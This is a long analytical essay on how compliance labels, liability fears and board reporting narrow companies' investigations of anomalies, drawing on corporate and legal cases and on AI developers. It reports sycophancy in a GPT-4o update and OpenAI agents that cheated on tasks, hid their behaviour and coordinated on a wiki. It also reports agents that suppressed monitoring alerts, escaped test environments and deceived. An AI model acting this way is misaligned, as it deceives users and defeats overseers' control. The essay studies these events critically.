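The case only partly fits the filtering claim. Compliance staff chose what to investigate and left out activity that mattered, but the legal definition of a suspicious transaction covered what they missed. The bank's managers narrowed the search to save money and then protected themselves from the consequences.

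### The model that felt off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually specific account of the decision to release a new model. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. A group of experienced staff also talked with each new model before release, in what the company called "vibe checks," and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Managers chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the model.

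Some testers were worried about the model's tone and style, but they did not tell their managers that it was sycophantic. OpenAI's review process gave concerns about tone and style little weight. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also measured some other misbehavior, such as deception, but mainly to track progress. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process, which also had no test for sycophancy. Because the concern was labeled as tone and style, nobody had to find out what the testers were reacting to before the model was released. A reviewer who pursued it might have tested how the model responded to an angry user, or to one about to quit a job on impulse.

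These categories did not come from a law, so the case is weak evidence about compliance. It is better evidence that an official list of tests can make people discount warnings from outside it. OpenAI suspects that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. If so, the user trial was a particularly bad check, because it also relied on what users liked.

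The managers' choice was more defensible than it looks now. A company that stopped a release every time someone disliked its tone would release very little. Testers may have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, though OpenAI has not published how often that happens.

### Where the labels came from

| Case | What staff relied on | What they did not pursue | Who exposed the problem |
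| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guadalupe | The idea of a routine leak | The total amount missing | Workers who went to the authorities |
| General Motors | "Customer convenience" | What else failed when the key moved | People outside the company |
| U.S. Bank | Caps based on staffing | Activity just below the caps | The bank's own testers, then regulators |
| GPT-4o | Formal tests and user ratings | Why the model felt off | Users and staff, after release |

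In all four cases, how people classified a problem affected how thoroughly they investigated it. This supports a broad version of the third premise, in which any established category can limit an investigation. It gives much less support to the version about legal categories, because the oil workers, car engineers, bank managers and product team made the labels and limits themselves, and in the first three cases the law required more than they did.

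As with the shuttle's O-rings, people studied these cases because they ended badly, so they show how a label can mislead people but not how often it does.

### The case that categories widen attention

People who favor compliance duties can point out that usually no one is responsible for investigating an anomaly that fits no category. A researcher may find it interesting, but no one has a budget for it or is evaluated on it. When a company creates a category, it has to decide who handles those cases, and those people then have a reason to look for more. Even the 30 overworked investigators at U.S. Bank had their jobs because the law required the bank to look for money laundering.

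GM's recall of the two other models is a good example. NHTSA opened an investigation into stalling in January 2003 and upgraded it that May. It surveyed 76 owners, all of whom called stalling a safety hazard, and it was preparing to ask for a recall when GM agreed to one. The cars stalled for a different reason than the Cobalt did. GM's engineers could have made the same argument about steering to the side of the road, but it would not have held up against a legal category and an agency to enforce it.

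The same thing happened late in the Guadalupe case. Until the 1990s, no agency had clear authority over the spill. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez disaster, and the Coast Guard used it to make Unocal dig up the contaminated beach without waiting for local permits. Some residents objected that treating a decades-old leak as an emergency could do more damage than the leak. Their objection may have been reasonable, but the dispute was now about how to clean up a spill that officials had long left alone.

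Studies of larger samples suggest that making someone responsible for results matters more than having formal procedures. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tracked 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity programs were followed by more women and Black people in management. Training managers about bias did little. Making dedicated staff or a committee responsible for results was followed by the broadest gains, and training worked better in workplaces that had done so. Edelman was skeptical of this kind of program, but the study suggests that some of them are effective.

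Parker and Nielsen (2009) surveyed 999 large Australian businesses for *Corporate Compliance Systems*. Businesses with more formal systems managed compliance somewhat better in practice, but managers' values and resources mattered at least as much. The businesses reported on themselves, so some may have exaggerated.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, avoided that problem by using government records on American industrial sites that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had promised to police themselves. The sites were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely when they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were the least likely to improve. A promise to investigate one's own failures therefore seems more reliable when outsiders also inspect,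 although the companies most in need of reform may change least.

All three studies measure compliance with known duties. None counts how many unexplained oddities people pursued, which is what the filtering claim is about. The studies make it plausible that a new category leads to real work, but they don't show whether that work extends to anything outside the category.

### An internal auditor for AI developers

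Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes one way to create an owner. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's ways of managing risk work. They are independent of senior management and report to the board. Schuett argues that they could identify ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

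At OpenAI in 2026, an auditor might have noticed that staff had no clear rule for escalating messages between agents. The team that found the message board in late May would then have had somewhere to report it. An auditor would be less likely to find out why the agents wrote to each other, because auditors examine procedures, and a procedure for investigating anomalies can be complete and well documented even if the people following it ask the wrong questions.

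Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain control of the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognize a bad practice. Events at U.S. Bank suggest that the problem of control is serious. Its compliance staff saw the flaw clearly, but a senior officer decided what reached the chief executive. An auditor with a direct line to the board could have bypassed that officer. But somebody had signed the software review, so an auditor who checked only for a signature would have found nothing wrong.

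### When OpenAI let behavior stop a release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trial looked good. A vague complaint like the one managers overruled in April 2025 could now, in principle, block a release. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy.

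In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behavior. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

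OpenAI provides the best evidence from an AI company that a category can widen attention. In early 2025, it mostly recorded deception to track progress. By late 2026, poor results on alignment tests were enough for it to cancel a release, which is expensive for a company with competitors. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The two decisions differ in more than the rule, however. By September 2026, OpenAI was under investigation in California over the Hugging Face attack and had been in the news for months. Another incident with a new model would have hurt the company badly, so Power might see the delay as protection against blame. That motive would not make the delay less useful, but it makes it hard to know whether OpenAI would have done the same without the investigation and news coverage.

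The reports also describe failures that OpenAI was testing for. They do not show that OpenAI found out why the model had become more deceptive, or that staff would have stopped the model over a failure nobody had thought to test for.

### What makes the difference

The timing of the label matters. GM staff marked the problem as non-safety when they opened the report, before anyone knew what the switch affected. Because of that label, the problem went to people who weighed costs. If staff had chosen the label at the end, someone would first have had to find out what the switch did.

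A law can require that order. Under American bank rules, a transaction counts as suspicious if it is unusual for the customer and the bank knows of "no reasonable explanation" after examining the facts. Staff cannot apply that definition without investigating, at least briefly, whether there is an explanation. Under most of SB 53's definition, a reviewer can close a case without learning anything about the model, for example by establishing that nobody died. The drawback of the bank definition is that it produces a great many reports about harmless customers.

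Money and authority matter as much as the wording of a rule. U.S. Bank worked under a broad legal definition of what to report, and it had working software and employees who understood the problem. It still missed thousands of transactions because it would not pay enough people to read the alerts. A new reporting duty for AI developers could likewise narrow what they investigate if they added no staff to handle it.

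Finally, a category does less harm when people regularly check what it leaves out. An AI developer could copy the bank's test and have researchers read a random sample of the alerts that its automated filters discard. If half of them mattered, the filters would be discarding too much. Such a test takes little work, but it only measures the problem. U.S. Bank ran one for five years, and its managers responded to the results by ending it.

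## Legal exposure, and what companies record and disclose

U.S. Bank's managers ended a test whose results counted against them. Any company that writes down a danger takes a similar risk, because a plaintiff or prosecutor can use the record to prove that the company knew about the danger.

Whether a company loses a lawsuit over an injury, and how much it pays, often depends on what it knew. In American courts, someone suing for negligence usually has to show that the company knew of a danger or should have known. If the company knew and carried on regardless, a jury may award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the company.

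Knowing about a problem can also start a reporting deadline, as it does under the rules for frontier developers and carmakers. The deadline may start if an engineer writes "the model is deceiving our monitors", but probably not if the engineer describes the same logs as "odd entries, fixed".

Lawsuits against AI companies already cite internal warnings. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users, and alleges that Altman and the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI. Warnings protect people if managers act on them, but ignored warnings can become evidence that managers knew of the risk.

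Ignorance is only a partial defense. A court can find that a company should have known about a problem, and judges sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it. But a plaintiff can use these rules only if a careful company would have looked into the problem, so a company that ignored a short note in a shared folder would face little legal risk from them.

### What privilege protects

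Legal privilege keeps certain communications and documents out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. A related rule, work-product protection, covers material that lawyers and their helpers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

Neither rule protects the underlying facts. A state can still demand a model's transcripts and question the engineer who read them. But privilege can protect the analysis, which is most of what a company wants from a root-cause investigation. For example, a memo to a lawyer explaining why the model acted as it did and which warnings staff missed could be protected.

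Courts usually treat a report that engineers wrote for their own purposes as an ordinary business record, which privilege doesn't protect. Companies that want privilege therefore put lawyers in charge of investigations. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects investigations of cyberattacks.

Schwarcz and colleagues discuss factors such as whether outside lawyers hired and supervised the cybersecurity firm, who paid it, whether it worked with anyone besides the lawyers, what its report contained, and who received the report. Each factor gives lawyers a reason to organize the work differently than engineers would. For example, sending the report to every engineer who could use it makes it look like a business document, as does including a list of recommended repairs.

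### What lawyers changed in breach investigations

According to Baker (2022), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed people on all sides of the response to a cyberattack: companies' security teams, lawyers who specialize in breaches, forensic investigators who work out how an intruder got in, insurers and insurance brokers. Baker considers such field research remarkable in a law review article.

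"How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity" found that lawyers had come to dominate the response to cyberattacks mainly because they promised to keep the findings confidential. To support a later claim of privilege, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their direct contact with the client's staff, and restricted who could read their conclusions. Some lawyers asked for no written report. A company could therefore pay for an investigation that gave its security team no written account of what to fix.

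Interviews are a good way to learn how people work and why, but they can't show how many later attacks a fuller report would have prevented. Forensic firms also have a commercial reason to complain about lawyers who limit the scope of their work. The study concerns attacks that companies had already decided to investigate, so it is better evidence that legal exposure makes investigations less useful than that it prevents them.

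The same restrictions could do more damage in an AI company. An outside firm can often trace an intruder from server logs, but explaining why a model behaves oddly may require its training data, many repeated experiments and help from the people who trained it. If lawyers limit who may discuss the findings, they may exclude the researchers most likely to recognize the cause.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the findings even when lawyers do not run the investigation, while requiring companies to disclose certain forensic evidence. This would remove the reason to keep the report from engineers.

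### The cost of knowing, with invented numbers

Suppose an anomaly has a 2% chance of being serious, and fixing a serious problem early would save the company $100 million. Investigating the anomaly is worth $2 million on average (0.02 × $100 million). The investigation costs $0.5 million in staff time, and its records add $2 million in expected liability because a future plaintiff could use them. The total expected cost is $2.5 million, which exceeds the benefit, so the company does not investigate. If the records carried no legal cost, investigating would save the company $1.5 million on average.

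Suppose instead that regulators sometimes punish companies for failing to investigate, and the expected penalty is $1 million. The company still loses $0.5 million if it investigates, but it now loses $1 million if it ignores the anomaly, so it investigates. Any expected penalty above $0.5 million would be enough to change its decision.

Privilege can also reverse the choice. If having lawyers direct the inquiry cuts the expected liability from $2 million to $0.5 million, investigating costs only $1 million in total. If the lawyers' restrictions also mean that engineers learn enough to fix only 60% of the serious problems, the inquiry is worth $1.2 million. The company still investigates, but it learns less than it would without the restrictions.

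| Situation | Gain from looking | Cost of looking | Penalty for not looking | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary inquiry | $2 million | $2.5 million | None | The company does not look |
| Ordinary inquiry, with a penalty for ignoring the anomaly | $2 million | $2.5 million | $1 million | The company looks |
| Privileged inquiry that works as well | $2 million | $1 million | None | The company looks |
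| Privileged inquiry with restrictions | $1.2 million | $1 million | None | The company looks but fails to fix 40% of serious problems |

The model includes only the company's own losses, so it leaves out any harm to outsiders that the company doesn't expect to pay for. If the anomaly could cause another $500 million of damage to other people, the inquiry would be worthwhile for society even though it would not be for the company.

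It also assumes that somebody already knows the chance of a serious problem is 2%. People investigate partly to estimate that chance, and one inquiry can explain several anomalies. The $2 million liability can also change, because a record that staff found a danger and promptly fixed it can help the company in court.

Finally, the people who make these choices within a company have different concerns. A researcher may pursue a puzzle because it interests her, while her manager worries about a deadline and a lawyer worries about what she writes in email. Few of them would ever weigh the risks of an investigation against its benefits.

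### The wiki episode

In May 2026, agents from OpenAI began writing to DseWiki, a German-language wiki. They traded ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behavior. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages. The story became public that September.

Outsiders exposed the episode, including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. The two found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. They also saw that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode.

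According to Reuters' sources, executives were dealing with the Hugging Face breach during the weeks when OpenAI kept the hijacking quiet. OpenAI replied that the two events were unrelated. That would explain why its report on Hugging Face left out the hijacking, but OpenAI could have announced it separately.

Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of such activity, and that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation, but its denial referred to "the incident." It does not clearly contradict the four people, who described an attempt to widen the inquiry.

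If the four sources are right, this is the most direct evidence so far that legal concerns limited what an AI company investigated. But the sources are anonymous, and the story does not give the legal advisers' reasons. The advisers may have resisted a wider search because they feared creating new evidence, or because they wanted a small team to finish one inquiry before starting another.

Fear of liability also differs from compliance framing because it depends on what a written finding would prove rather than on whether a rule applies. A lawyer worried about a lawsuit may therefore be most cautious about putting the most important anomalies in writing.

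### Demands from the states

In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the tests until it could show they would be run safely.

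A company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant records, even without a court order. After receiving their letter, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit.

Keeping old transcripts and messages also helps anyone looking for a root cause. But it doesn't make staff write down anything new, and people who know lawyers may read their messages can talk in person instead.

On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. Katherine Robertson, who was leading the investigation, said in mid-September that Alabama had not received everything it sought. She wanted OpenAI to tell the state, "Hey, here's what we did wrong, here's what didn't work" (Knowles, 2026).

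An engineer would want the same thing from a good root-cause report. But Alabama had not yet decided whether to take further legal action, so a frank answer could have become evidence in its case.

California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The same day, OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It sent them when models had bypassed an organization's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. An agent that left notes inside OpenAI's own network would not have led to a notice, because there was no outside organization to notify.

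### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means interfering with rights a community shares. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, on unfair competition and nuisance, rather than SB 53. The state can therefore sue over an attack that its emergency office considered too minor to report.

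Bonta relies heavily on what OpenAI knew. He alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the testing environment. Ignoring signs is very different from missing them, and the case may depend partly on which one the state can prove. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which shows another legal risk of writing things down, because a company that adopts a strict safety policy gives the state a standard to hold it to.

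Bonta also uses OpenAI's publications against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Publishing this work may have earned OpenAI trust, but it gave the state material for its case.

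Bonta also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers are based on the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of the incidents.

The complaint is one side's account, and at least one statement in it seems to conflict with what OpenAI has published. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI wrote in its August report that its own staff had found the connection.

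Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

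California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading promise. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it operates, which could matter much more to the company than the fines.

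### Whom SB 53 protects

Employees who report a danger risk harms that the company leaves out of its calculation, including losing their jobs. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against those whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

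The law also protects covered employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. That duty could lead to some investigation, since the developer needs progress to report.

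Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. California's general labor law still protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor, but an engineer who finds a message board used by AI agents may not suspect that anyone has broken a law. If she works on servers rather than safety risks, SB 53 probably does not cover her. Even a safety researcher would need grounds to connect the board to a catastrophic risk. She could more easily rely on the law if she knew that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, because that would violate SB 53.

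### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1, 2026. They replied on October 8 with an open letter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before.

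OpenAI, however, said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. Duball reports that one of the three was OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face review. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

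OpenAI could have had good reasons to control what its staff sent to METR. Details of an unpatched security flaw are useful to attackers, and a company can lose legal privilege over a document by giving it to an outsider. But OpenAI has not publicly cited either one. It would help to know whether other employees shared similar material through similar channels and kept their jobs.

SB 53 may not help the researchers much, whichever account is right. The law protects researchers who report a serious danger to certain recipients, such as the attorney general. METR is not one of those recipients, because it is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI's staff. The law therefore does not protect a researcher who sends an outside evaluator like METR a puzzling transcript to find out whether it is dangerous.

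If the researchers are right about their colleagues' fear, that fear also hinders work on anomalies that no one yet understands, because people often find out that an odd result matters by talking about it informally. However, the claim about fear comes from people who had already left the company and were in a dispute with it.

### Liability as a reason to investigate

Lawsuits and subpoenas can also make companies investigate more thoroughly. OpenAI gave California a much higher count of incidents than it had given the public. A company that expects to pay for the next attack has a financial reason to find out what caused the last one. A record of a careful inquiry is also valuable if a court may later ask whether the company investigated.

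Courts and regulators pay more attention to some incidents than others, though. OpenAI faced legal exposure over the Hugging Face attack whether or not it investigated, but nobody outside the company knew about the message board in May, so OpenAI was unlikely to be penalized for ignoring it. Liability therefore probably encourages investigation most after someone has been harmed and discourages it most before, when a warning would be more useful.

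Dates would help separate the two effects. If OpenAI began searching its past tests for other escapes before the states wrote to it in August, its own concerns may have driven the search. If the search began only after a subpoena or a call from a reporter, outside pressure is a better explanation.

Another test would look at anomalies that harmed no one outside the company. If liability mostly encourages investigation, staff should have written at least as many explanations of these cases after August 2026 as before. If liability mostly discourages investigation, they should have kept repairing the immediate effects but written fewer explanations. A company could also compare lawyers' investigations of anomalies with engineers' investigations of similar ones, and count how often each group identified a cause and changed something because of it.

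California may obtain some of these records through its lawsuit, but OpenAI can claim privilege over legal advisers' messages about whether to widen the inquiry.

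## Board oversight, and what directors must be told

A company's directors usually meet a few times a year and rely on managers to tell them what matters. They rarely see a transcript or an engineer's memo. If managers pass on only the problems that fit a legal category, even a careful board may never hear about an odd behavior that fits none. Delaware law largely determines how much directors must do to stay informed, because most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, incorporate there.

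### From a researcher's note to a quarterly report

Managers condense information before it reaches a board, which saves time but removes detail. They summarize it, rate problems by severity, and enter the larger ones in a risk register, a list of known dangers with a rating and an owner for each. A fixed agenda then limits how long directors spend on each subject, and so how much detail they hear.

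Suppose a researcher records the note that a model left in the shared folder. She writes that nothing in the model's instructions mentioned other agents, that a second note seems to answer the first, and that she doesn't know why a model would do this. Her record might change like this over the next three months:

| Stage | Wording | What has gone missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher's record | "Model left a note for other agents. Another note seems to answer it. Cause unknown." | Nothing yet |
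| Team's weekly summary | "Agents wrote to a shared folder. We blocked write access." | The reply and the unknown cause |
| Severity rating | "Low: no harm, no outside access" | The researcher's reason for recording it |
| Risk register | "Sandbox settings: 14 low-severity cases, all fixed" | How this case differed from the other 13 |
| Quarterly report to the board | "Sandbox security: green, no open issues" | The fact that there were any cases |

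Every line is accurate, and nobody has hidden anything. A director who asked whether any sandbox problems were still open would get an honest no. Most of the damage happened in the weekly summary, where the team reported a repair to the folder instead of the question about the model, and the case then counted as closed. The O-ring analysis lost its warning about cold in much the same way before it reached NASA's top-level review.

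Directors can't read every researcher's notes, so a company has to leave most of them out of its reports to the board. But it could rate a case partly by how well anyone understood it. Under that rule, the note would have stayed open, and managers might have had to tell the board that agents were writing to one another and nobody knew why.

### What *Caremark* and *Stone* require

Stockholders can enforce directors' duties through a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Because directors normally decide whether a company sues, the stockholders must first give specific reasons to doubt that the board could decide impartially. One such reason is that most of the directors would probably be liable themselves. Judges usually decide before trial whether the reasons are sufficient, and at that stage they assume that the stockholders'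 specific allegations are true.

The modern duty of oversight dates from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company whose employees were accused of paying for patient referrals. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, wrote that directors must try to ensure that they receive important information about business performance as well as legal compliance. But the court reserved liability for extreme cases, such as a board that made no attempt to set up a reporting system.

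In *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard. Directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. The usual example of the second failure is ignoring warning signs, which lawyers call red flags. Either way, directors must have known they were not doing their duty, so carelessness is not enough.

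The bank in that case, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. FinCEN, the same agency that later penalized U.S. Bank, had concluded that AmSouth's program against money laundering lacked adequate board oversight. The stockholders still lost, because the board had approved policies, assigned staff to the work and received periodic reports, and the stockholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. A board can therefore meet its legal duty even if its reporting system works badly.

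### Breaking the law and losing a bet

By late 2007, Citigroup had about $55 billion at stake in subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit). When borrowers stopped paying, the bank lost billions. Its stockholders argued that the directors had ignored red flags, including rising foreclosures, bankrupt lenders and a newspaper column warning of a housing bubble.

*In Re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009) dismissed stockholders' claims that Citigroup's directors had failed in their oversight duties. Oversight cases typically involve directors who failed to monitor employees who broke the law, but these stockholders were complaining about business decisions that had turned out badly. Chandler, who led the Court of Chancery, thought judges were poorly placed to evaluate such decisions because people tend to see a bet as foolish once they know it failed.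 Directors who feared paying for every loss would also avoid risks worth taking. Citigroup had a committee for monitoring risk, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007.

Chandler did not rule out liability for failing to monitor business risk. Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm that had represented defendants in the case, wrote in *In re Citigroup* (2009) that such a claim is even harder to win than an ordinary oversight claim.

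### Listeria at Blue Bell

In 2015, three people died in an outbreak of listeria bacteria that investigators traced to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers.

A Blue Bell stockholder alleged that managers had known about the contamination for two years without telling the board. The managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings don't mention them. The directors did hear good news, including that an outside sanitation audit "went well." On February 13, 2015, Texas health officials notified Blue Bell that they had found listeria in its products. The board met on February 19 without discussing it. Blue Bell began a limited recall on February 23, and the directors first discussed the problem on February 25.

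A lower court dismissed the suit, reasoning that the stockholder was really complaining about how well Blue Bell's controls worked. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) reversed that decision. The complaint described a board with no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report on it. The directors answered that Blue Bell had to meet government safety standards and that inspectors regularly visited its plants. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, replied that this showed only that managers were following the standards "in a nominal way." Food safety was "mission critical" to an ice cream company, so the board had to make its own effort to monitor it.

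The ruling allowed the case to continue. It did not establish that the allegations were true or that the directors were liable.

### What Boeing's directors did not receive

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly forced the plane's nose down. The software relied on a single sensor prone to false readings.

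In *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), stockholders alleged that the board never received Boeing's own analysis, which found that MCAS could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, or employees' complaints about safety and pressure to build planes faster. They also alleged that the Safety Review Board, the company's main internal channel for safety concerns, had no link to the directors.

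After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet would average one fatal MCAS crash every two to three years if Boeing did not correct the software. Boeing also judged the risk unacceptable. Its chief executive told the board that the plane was safe.

In July 2018, Boeing's test department warned executives in a letter about schedule pressure and eroding safety margins. But the manager who forwarded the letter to the chief engineer described it as mainly a request for better pay and benefits.

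When the board heard about "safety," it was usually the safety of factory workers. After the second crash, the chief executive added safety figures to his monthly report, including lost workdays and recorded injuries.

Airplane safety did not fit the board's compliance categories either. The Audit Committee oversaw risk and compliance, but its charter did not mention airplane safety. In December 2018, the chief compliance officer's update to the committee did not list product safety as a compliance risk. That month, the full board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, the board decided to delay any internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs or it judged one appropriate. Zurn, a judge on the Court of Chancery, wrote that the board had treated the crash as an "anomaly," a public relations problem and a litigation risk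 instead of investigating the plane.

This is much like what the filtering claim predicts. But the Audit Committee spent most of its time on production and finance, as did the board when it discussed the 737 MAX. Commercial pressure therefore explains the neglect at least as well as compliance framing does.

Zurn also ruled before trial. She let the oversight claim against the directors proceed on both grounds from *Stone*, because the complaint alleged that they had set up no reporting system for airplane safety and had ignored the first crash. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

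### Which side a strange but lawful behavior falls on

Suppose an AI company's agents start leaving notes for one another, nobody investigates, and a year later the habit leads to an expensive accident. Because the notes broke no law, the directors could say, under Chandler's reasoning, that managers had made a lawful but mistaken judgment about risk.

The stockholders would answer that safety is mission critical to a company whose main product is a powerful AI model. That is a good argument. Strine stressed that Blue Bell made essentially one product, but Zurn applied the mission-critical idea to Boeing, which had four lines of business.

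However, both companies worked under detailed safety regulation, which Zurn mentioned alongside the importance of safety to Boeing's business. SB 53 regulates frontier developers, but far less than the FAA regulates aircraft makers. Both cases also involved products the public used. Directors could argue that no customer's safety depended on an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

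The larger difficulty is that "mission critical" describes a subject, not a particular event. The safety of a company's models would probably count as mission critical, so a board that never discussed it would struggle to defend itself. But directors who received quarterly reports on whether the models could help build weapons would have a strong defense, even if the reports never mentioned unexplained behavior.

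The notes could still be a red flag if they reached the board. Zurn described a red flag as evidence of corporate misconduct, which would exclude most anomalies. But she counted the first crash as one, and a crash does not itself prove that anyone broke a law, so a lawful but alarming event might also qualify. A note in a shared folder is a much weaker warning than a crash that killed 189 people, and by the time it reached the directors, it would probably look like a problem with sandbox settings that had already been fixed.

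### Safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI said in September 2024 that company leaders brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee can delay a launch. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments of models and on monitoring after release.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can require safeguards for a release, or stop it, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. On safety and security questions, those directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of stockholders' financial interests.

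Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the board's directors, and Anthropic designed it to elect a majority eventually. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic followed in 2025, executives who decided that a model's safeguards were sufficient had to send the decision and the evidence to the board and the trust before going ahead. The officer in charge of the policy also had to update the board regularly on substantial cases of noncompliance.

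These rules mostly require companies to inform directors when they are about to release a model or, at Anthropic, when someone has broken the policy. The message board that OpenAI's agents started in May 2026 was neither a release decision nor an obvious breach, so rules like these would not clearly have required anyone to mention it. Managers can still tell directors more than the rules require.

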